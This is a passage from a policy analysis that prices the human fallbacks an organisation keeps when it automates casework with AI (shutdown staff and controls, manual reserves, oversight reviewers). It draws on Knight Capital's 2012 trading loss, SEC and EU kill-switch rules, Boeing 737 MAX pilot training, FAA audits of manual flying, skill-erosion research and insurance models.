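Testing the reviewers adds little to the cost. Two tests a year, each with 200 cases at ten minutes a case, take 67 hours per reviewer, which fits within the roughly 290 hours of training already in the budget. If preparing and verifying each test case takes half an hour, the tests cost another $11,400 a year, bringing the total for one seat to about $611,000.

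Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements of the nuclear rules for reviewers: a minimum amount of checking without the AI, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the errors people must be able to detect rather than on hours worked. The office can then shorten or lengthen the practice when test scores change.

### The people and equipment needed to stop the AI

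Shutdown needs the least practice. Training six people who have other jobs, with four days of drills each per year, costs about $11,000 in total. Keeping one of them on call all year at $1,000 a week costs another $52,000, nearly five times as much as the training.

A rota of six people is enough to keep one person on call, but not two. *Being On-Call* reports that Google limits its reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, to 25% of their time on call. Under that limit, a team at a single site needs at least eight people to keep both a primary and a secondary engineer always on call. In the office, eight people and two on-call payments would raise the yearly cost from $63,000 to about $119,000.

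The technical controls are harder to price. Automated trading is a useful benchmark because regulators require firms to have such controls and have estimated their cost. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits.

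According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), building a risk control system from scratch would take the equivalent of one and a half people three months and cost about $168,000 in staff time and $102,500 in hardware and software. Upgrading an existing system would take two weeks and cost about $39,500. The SEC estimated an average setup cost of $51,000 per firm, assuming that only 5% of firms would have to start from scratch. It estimated yearly maintenance at about $47,000.

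Firms and other commenters gave much higher figures. One estimated that building or buying the technology would cost $500,000 to $1 million a year, and another put the cost of building it above $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. Both sides could be right, since a firm with good controls would spend far less than a firm with none. For an organisation that has just put an AI system into service without any stop controls, the cost of building from scratch is a better estimate than the average.

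The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that each broker spends about $92,000 a year, made up of 160 hours of staff time at about $448 an hour and $20,500 for hardware and software. This covers the whole rule, including written procedures and an annual certification by the chief executive, so a stop switch alone should cost less. The SEC used the same $20,500 figure in 2010, so it probably doesn't reflect a new measurement.

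If the office's controls cost $92,000, shutdown competence costs about $155,000 a year. Building a system from scratch would add about $270,000 in the first year.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million after its automated order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

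A technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When 212 customer orders reached that server, the old code kept sending orders to the market even after it had filled the originals. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes.

Knight had people watching, but they could do little with what they saw. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already.

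There was also no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. The technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If someone on call had taken 15 minutes to find a computer and log in, about $150 million would already have been lost. On-call staff are therefore suitable only for failures that do damage slowly. A system that can do this much harm in a minute needs an automatic stop, and people on duty to handle whatever the stop misses.

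The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. It also requires the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the system while the firm is trading, with alerts within five seconds. If trading takes 2,000 hours a year, staffing these two roles requires 2.3 full-time posts. At the office's wages, this costs $229,000, compared with $52,000 for one person on call, although the trader might be at work anyway.

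Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, accepts a mix of switches and procedures as long as one decision can withdraw every order. Such a control would have helped at Knight, where staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading.

The benefits look large next to the SEC's cost estimate. At $92,000 per broker, the US rule costs the 500 brokers it now covers about $46 million a year, so it pays for itself if it prevents one loss like Knight's every ten years. If each broker spent $2 million a year, the total would be $1 billion, and the rule would have to prevent more than two such losses a year. The economy also gains less than the broker does from preventing a loss, because some of Knight's loss went to other traders who got better prices.

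However, a firm can spend the money and still lack a working stop. The US rule already applied to Knight, and its compliance staff had concluded that its controls were adequate. They had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Ten months before the disaster, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but didn't review its controls more broadly.

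The cheapest protection would have been a second person checking the installation. The SEC found that a written procedure for such a check could have prevented the event. National regulators still differ in how they supervise pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing, which led ESMA to issue new guidance (ESMA, 2026). The guidance also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

### When stopping isn't enough

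By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. A kill switch cancels waiting orders, but it can't undo completed trades. Somebody had to work out what positions Knight held and how to close them, which is manual work that requires knowledge of the market. The EU rules require firms to be able to shut down without disrupting the market and to have another way of managing outstanding orders and positions. Firms must test these arrangements every year and train staff in them.

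The same is true of the office. If cases can wait for months, six people who know how to turn off the AI may be enough. If some cases can't wait, turning it off creates another emergency, and the office also needs the 28 people who can do the essential work. Without them, the people in charge might hesitate to stop a faulty AI because bad service seems better than none.

| What the service requires | What the office keeps | Yearly cost |
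|---|---|---|
| It can stop, and errors are easy to undo | Shutdown | $155,000 |
| Essential work must continue | Shutdown and manual | $622,000 |
| It can stop, but errors are hard to undo | Shutdown and oversight | $766,000 |
| Essential work must continue, and errors are hard to undo | All three | $1,233,000 |
| The same, with an immediate takeover by idle staff | All three | $3,566,000 |

The manual cover in the second and fourth rows comes from people with other jobs who practise one week in six. Part-time trainees and the practice system would add $340,000 to each of those rows.

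How long a service can safely stop matters as much as whether it can stop at all. An office that can suspend work for three days has time to call people in from other jobs, but it still needs the full manual reserve if repairing the AI could take longer than customers can wait. An organisation should therefore compare the safe length of a stop with the longest plausible repair.

Some people can cover more than one of the three abilities. The 28 people in the manual reserve could take turns in the oversight seat, which would occupy about 18% of each person's working year. They would already be practising one week in six, so the office could drop the separate training for reviewers and save one post, or $100,000. The arrangement also works in an emergency, because nobody needs to review the AI's decisions while it is switched off. But the arrangement fails if the AI has to keep handling some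 cases while people take over the rest.

### What changes the ranking

With the original assumptions, shutdown competence costs $155,000 a year, manual cover by people with other jobs $467,000, one oversight seat $611,000 and an idle manual reserve $2.8 million. The next table uses different assumptions about the manual reserve.

| Assumption changed | People held | Idle | One week in six |
|---|---|---|---|
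| None | 28 | $2.8 million | $0.47 million |
| Loss of 5% each half-year | 24 | $2.4 million | $0.40 million |
| Loss of 20% each half-year | 40 | $4.0 million | $0.67 million |
| Lead time of six months | 23 | $2.3 million | $0.38 million |
| Lead time of three years | 38 | $3.8 million | $0.63 million |
| 50 people needed | 69 | $6.9 million | $1.15 million |
| 20% loss and three-year lead time | 77 | $7.7 million | $1.28 million |

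Part-time manual cover costs less than one oversight seat, but doubling either the rate of loss or the lead time is enough to reverse this. The required level of service matters more, because the reserve grows in direct proportion to it. Before cutting training, an organisation should therefore ask whether it could manage an emergency with 10 people instead of 20.

Fast decay and a long lead time together also raise the reserve by more than the sum of their separate effects. Doubling the loss rate alone raises it from 28 people to 40, and doubling the lead time alone raises it to 38, but doubling both raises it to 77. For a skill that decays fast and has a long lead time, shortening the training or keeping a steady intake of trainees will probably save more than reducing practice time.

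The price of the AI has little direct effect on the ranking, because none of the main costs depends on it. It does affect whether automation is still worthwhile after paying for the fallback. With all three abilities and a part-time manual reserve, automation saves money if the AI costs less than about $8.8 million a year. With an idle reserve, the limit is $6.4 million. At the assumed price of $1 million, automation saves a large amount with either reserve.

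A lower price can change the ranking by increasing the volume of work. If the office continues to review 10% of decisions, oversight costs more than even the idle manual reserve once volume reaches about five million cases a year. The essential service might still need only 20 people if the extra work is optional, but the manual reserve has to grow if customers come to depend on the extra work.

Shutdown is the cheapest option only if its controls cost less than about $400,000 a year. Above that, it costs more than part-time manual cover. The lowest figure from the brokers' side was $500,000, and an organisation with many connected systems may well face a bill of that size. It still can't save money by keeping only manual cover, because people can't safely take over a task while a faulty system continues to act on it.

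### Software, medical scans and payments

Software maintenance is the easiest of these functions to stop. If AI normally writes and checks the changes, a company can freeze all changes while the existing version keeps running. This is safe until the software develops a serious fault or somebody discovers a security hole. The company then needs a few people who can write and check a repair themselves.

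If five people are enough, the company must hold seven to allow for the same losses and lead time, but Google's rule for a rota with two people on call requires eight. Eight people practising one week in six cost $133,000 a year. The company must also make sure the freeze happens. Gan and Gan point out that code can still compile when an automated scanner has failed to analyse it, so unchecked changes can keep reaching customers unless a failed check blocks them.

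If a hospital stops an AI from reading medical images, routine scans might wait a few days, but a scan for a suspected stroke can't, so the hospital needs enough radiologists to read the urgent ones. If that again means a reserve of 28, at an assumed $400,000 a year each, having them practice one week in six costs about $1.9 million a year. The same practice can support both manual and oversight competence, because the two skills overlap so much in this work. A hospital where radiologists already read some scans before they see the AI's answer may have most of this practice in place.

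Payment processing may involve far too much volume for people to take over. If a company handles a million payments a day and each takes 10.5 minutes by hand, it would need nearly 22,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The practical fallback is a second automated system, perhaps an older one with simple rules, and a small team for urgent or disputed payments. Most of the spending in the cost formula then moves from people to equipment.

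Stopping payments could leave people without wages or unable to pay for food, so the company would need to keep the second system ready to run. It should also set automatic limits that apply before money leaves, as brokers do with orders. Switching off the AI won't bring back a payment that has already gone to the wrong account, just as stopping Knight's system couldn't undo its completed trades, so the company will also need people who can trace and recover the money.

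## Case evidence on why fallback budgets are cut

In the office example, keeping all three abilities with part-time staff costs between $1.2 million and $1.6 million a year, while automation saves $9 million. Even at that price, a fallback is easy to cut because nothing visibly gets worse the next day. Cases from aviation, accounting and disaster policy show several ways this happens, and in most of them nobody decided that people should lose the ability to take over.

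### Training that a seller promises to avoid

Airlines pay to train their pilots, so a manufacturer can win orders by making the training shorter. Boeing promised that pilots of its existing 737 NG could move to the 737 MAX without a simulator session. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the terms Boeing offered Southwest Airlines, citing a letter from Southwest. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for every MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots couldn't fly the two models interchangeably. It would also cover direct training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or simulator sessions.

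The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That total seems to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. At $1 million per aircraft, the 34 Southwest already had and the 246 on firm order come to $280 million. The committee also assumed that a simulator requirement would trigger these payments, although the contract dealt with simulator costs separately. A requirement would still have kept pilots from switching freely between the models until they had done a simulator session.

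The training would have cost much less than the penalty. At the airline rates used earlier, a day of simulator training costs about $4,000 per pilot, or $40 million for Southwest's nearly 10,000 pilots. The wait was a harder problem, because Southwest had three MAX simulators in January 2020. If pilots trained in pairs for four hours and the simulators ran 20 hours a day, training them all would have taken 11 months and left no simulator time for anything else. American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots, who would have taken 14 months to train at the same rate.

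In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted training without a simulator, and the course it approved took about two hours on a computer. Boeing had announced in a press release two years earlier that pilots wouldn't need a simulator, and it gave an award to the team that developed the training. Boeing didn't want airlines to do more than the legal minimum. In 2017 its chief technical pilot for the 737 talked one airline out of setting its own simulator requirement, and later boasted of saving Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

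The training goal also influenced how Boeing described the aircraft. In 2013 employees discussed MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function could increase the "certification and training impact". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't share this finding with the FAA. MCAS later played a key role in two crashes that killed 346 people, and in January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

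Two former Boeing executives told the committee that the aim had been safety, since a pilot who flies both models in one day shouldn't have to remember which one they are flying. That is a good reason to make two aircraft alike, but it doesn't explain why Boeing discouraged an airline from doing extra training. The crashes also don't prove that a simulator requirement would have prevented them. In 2015 FAA specialists listed six MAX systems that might call for more training, and MCAS was not among them, so a simulator course based on that list might not have covered an MCAS failure.

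### Losses that nobody measures

The FAA advised airlines on manual flying in 2013 but three years later could not tell whether they had followed the advice, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said pilots rarely, if ever, encountered.

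With a sample of nine, the share of all airlines that discouraged hand-flying could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. But the finding about the regulator doesn't depend on the sample. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but said that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year would fly 90 hours by hand at 90% automation and 45 at 95%, so an error of five percentage points in the estimate could mean that pilots get half as much practice as assumed.

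None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying manually, so a training manager who wanted to protect those hours would have struggled to show how many there were, let alone what pilots gained from them.

An organisation may discover that its staff have lost skills only when it switches the automation off. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm whose managers stopped using software that automated its fixed-asset accounting. The software had seemed to work well. Withdrawing it disrupted employees' daily work and the firm's processes, and both the employees and the firm had to find ways to recover. The researchers concluded that the automation had played a key part in eroding the accountants' skills.

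The study covers only one firm, and some of the disruption could have come from losing a useful tool rather than skill. But the firm chose when to stop using the software, whereas a sudden failure would have given its accountants no time to prepare. Frimpong argues that organisations often expect human capabilities to return naturally when they remove an AI system, which would explain why managers see no need to budget for the recovery.

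*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how reliance on automation makes individuals and organisations complacent. People then pay less attention to what the system is doing, to maintaining their own skills and to checking the output. Their skills fade, and workers and managers may both fail to acknowledge this, in which case nobody asks for more training.

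### Visible savings and invisible prevention

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, points out that labour is among the most visible costs on a company's accounts, so cutting jobs or freezing hiring produces a quick financial gain. The loss of judgement and experience appears later, and the accounts don't list it separately. The paper synthesises other research and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

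In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the best-known measurement of a similar bias, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined US election returns with data on natural disasters and government spending. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. On that estimate, a government that moves $1 million from preparedness to relief gains support while allowing about $15 million of future damage.

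The $15 estimate is for disaster spending and doesn't apply to pilot training or AI oversight. It also reflects the level of preparedness spending at the time, and a much larger budget would probably prevent less damage per dollar. The finding about incentives transfers better, because a manager who pays for a fallback also gets little credit for an emergency that goes well. But a company's board, unlike voters, can ask for the results of a test in which staff work without the automation, and judge the manager on those.

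### Cuts that happen a little at a time

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as taking place within three limits, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. People may not notice how close they are, because one safeguard can weaken without causing an accident as long as the others hold.

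The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that two changes had left US airline pilots with fewer chances to practise hand-flying, and that the number would probably keep falling. By 2016 the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation and satellite navigation, which make flights more efficient and fit more aircraft into the same airspace. Airlines also required pilots to use the autopilot to keep the closer vertical spacing allowed above 29,000 feet. Both changes had good reasons, and neither was meant to reduce pilots' skills.

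A training budget can shrink in the same way. If an organisation cuts practice by 10% a year, it has lost about half of it after seven years. If the automation has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year, there is a 70% chance that none occurs in that time. Managers could easily take seven years without a failure as evidence that the cuts did no harm, but those years provide no evidence about the fallback because nobody had to use it.

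Rasmussen's account is a conceptual model, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift or where its safety limit lies. It is more useful as a warning against reviewing training spending only year by year, because every cut will look small. Comparing current training with the level at which staff last passed a test without the automation shows how much has been cut in total.

### Costs missing from the business case

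A proposal to automate a job usually lists the wages saved and the price of the new system. Gan and Gan describe a decision protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) that also accounts for reduced resilience and the loss of tacit knowledge, which is what experienced people know but have never written down. Standard analyses leave out both, and including them can change the recommendation from automating a role to keeping it or giving the person an AI tool.

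A hypothetical example shows how leaving expected losses out of a budget can change the decision to automate. A company could replace a reviewer who costs $100,000 a year with an AI system that costs $20,000, which appears to save $80,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a failure in which the reviewer would prevent $2 million of damage. The expected loss without the reviewer is $100,000 a year, more than the saving, so the company should keep the reviewer. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $60,000 and automation is cheaper.

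Nobody is likely to know whether the true figure is 3% or 5%. A manager who favours the project can pick the lower one, and the analysis will look just as thorough. Pricing the loss still helps, because colleagues can challenge a number in the proposal. They can also ask for a cheaper fallback, such as a part-time reserve.

### How to tell waste from loss

Some cuts to fallback spending are justified. In economic models, a small reserve can be the best choice even when managers foresee the loss of skill, and a training programme can include hours that teach nothing. Penttinen, who co-wrote both studies of skill erosion, argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. The erosion becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to handle if the automation fails.

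An organisation can therefore first check whether it would ever ask people to do the task, judge the output or answer for the result. If not, it can stop paying for the skill. The IT services firm did need its accountants to do the work once the software was gone. Whether it should have paid to keep their skills up still depends on how the cost of the disruption compares with the cost of years of practice.

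Where people remain responsible, the organisation can run the kind of randomised test described earlier, cutting practice for half of its staff. It should decide beforehand how much decline it can accept. Suppose reviewers now catch 50% of planted errors and the organisation could tolerate 40%. If the cut does no harm, the test needs about 310 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall that large, assuming that the false-alarm rate stays the same and that results from the same reviewer aren't closely related. In a much smaller test, finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the cut is safe, because the test would also miss many harmful cuts.

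Experienced people may keep a skill for months after their training is cut, so an early test could make useful training look wasteful. The effects of taking on fewer trainees take even longer to show, and testing current staff won't reveal them. The organisation would also have to track how many people are in training and how long they take to qualify.

Other common evidence can't show whether a cut removed waste or weakened people's ability to take over. Good results with the automation running may not depend on people's skills, and people's own opinions of those skills can mislead. Of the 30 airline pilots in Gillen's simulator study, 80% reported that they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. But their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the 4 that the FAA's standard required.

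By these standards, Boeing had some evidence that the simulator training it was trying to avoid might be useful. One test pilot's slow response was a good reason to run the same failure with a larger group of airline pilots who had taken only the computer course, though it couldn't establish how they would perform.

### What legal minimums and tests protect

In January 2013 the FAA issued an alert encouraging hand-flying, which airlines could ignore without breaking any rule. In November it published a training rule that required pilots to fly arrivals and departures manually in a simulator. An airline that is short of money can drop the recommended hand-flying at once, but it has to keep the required simulator training. Minimum practice requirements for nuclear operators protect their time on shift in the same way.

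But a regulator needs accurate information to set an adequate minimum. The FAA specialists who evaluated training for the MAX didn't know that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it much more power over the aircraft. A year earlier, they had disagreed with Boeing's plan to avoid simulators and noted that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of what training costs their customers. They eventually accepted that Boeing had resolved their concerns about systems other than MCAS. A regulator that sets a minimum amount of practice for people overseeing AI would face the same pressure from suppliers, and would also depend on them to explain what had changed in each new version.

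Tests can protect a fallback budget only if the automation is off, so that cutting too much produces failures that managers have to explain. An examiner told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the chance of a mistake. The rules allowed varying levels of automation, so a pilot could pass without showing much manual skill.

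The same auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor automated systems. They found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and cited experts who believed that pilots focus on the skills they expect examiners to assess. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected measurement as the basis for training. The auditors left the recommendation open because they also wanted measurable tasks. They had also asked for standards to judge whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA pointed to its new training rule but didn't explain how it knew the added training would be enough, so the auditors left that recommendation open too.

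### Why insurers would have to inspect

Liability can protect fallback skill by making its loss expensive. The Southwest contract instead made training expensive, because Boeing had to pay if pilots needed more of it. Even liability that penalises lost skill is a weaker incentive when an organisation bears only part of the harm, and insurance can weaken it further by paying the organisation's share.

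*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a professional firm, such as a radiology group, that uses AI and promises to compensate clients if an error gets past its staff. In the paper's illustrative scenario, the AI fails in 25% of cases. Staff who have kept their skills rescue 84% of the failures, and staff who haven't rescue 17%. Clients can prove 60% of the failures that remain. If the firm promises $100,000 for each proven failure, its expected cost per case is about $2,400 with skilled staff (25% × 16% × 60% × $100,000) and $12,400 with unskilled staff. The difference of about $10,000 per case is the firm's financial reward for keeping its staff skilled.

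The table applies Bauer's formula to different insurance arrangements. Insurers add 25% to expected claims. An insurer that doesn't inspect firms charges them all the same premium, calculated as if half the firms in the profession are skilled.

| Arrangement | Skilled firm's cost | Unskilled firm's cost | Reward for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2,400 | $12,400 | $10,000 |
| Insurer pays everything, no inspection | $9,300 | $9,300 | $0 |
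| Insurer pays 60%, no inspection | $6,500 | $10,500 | $4,000 |
| Insurer pays 60%, full inspection | $2,800 | $14,300 | $11,500 |

Without inspection, skill saves the firm money only on the share of claims it pays itself. Inspection allows skill to lower the premium too. Skill can then save the firm more than it would with no insurance, because the insurer's 25% charge is based on each firm's true risk and falls as that risk falls.

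Buying more insurance doesn't by itself give a firm more reason to keep skilled people. A firm with $1.2 million of its own capital and $1.8 million of cover can promise $3 million. If the insurer doesn't inspect, the firm still risks only its own $1.2 million, so skill saves it no more than if it had promised $1.2 million without insurance. With full inspection, skill saves it nearly three times as much. General liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, while new AI policies offered limits in the tens of millions. By Bauer's reasoning, these higher limits will strengthen the incentive to keep skilled people only where insurers check for them.

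An insurer acting alone has no reason to inspect. In the table's third arrangement, a skilled firm pays a premium of about $5,600 for expected claims of about $1,500. Full inspection would reduce the premium to $1,800, so the insurer would be paying to cut its own income. The firm would keep the difference, and clients would benefit because more skilled firms could prove their skill. Bauer therefore proposes policies that disclose the standard of inspection and price it separately, so that firms can pay for it.

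Competition might lead insurers to inspect some firms even without such a policy. A rival insurer could inspect the skilled firm, offer to cover it for $2,500 and still make a profit. Bauer's result assumes a fixed method of setting premiums, but Bauer acknowledges that competition could push premiums closer to the risk of the firms that buy cover. No data yet show whether this will happen.

The reward also shrinks as AI improves. The table's 25% failure rate is high for a system in professional use. At 1%, every amount in the table would be one twenty-fifth as large, and the reward for an uninsured firm would drop from $10,000 per case to $400. The cost of keeping people in practice wouldn't fall with it, so liability would give a firm reason to maintain the skill only if it handles many cases or the possible damages are very large.

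An inspection must also measure whether staff can do the work without the AI. Bauer suggests that insurers could look at training logs, staffing rosters and drills in handling exceptions. But records may not show how much practice staff get. The airlines' training programmes, for example, didn't state how much manual flying pilots had to do. An insurer would learn more from how staff perform in tests with the AI switched off.
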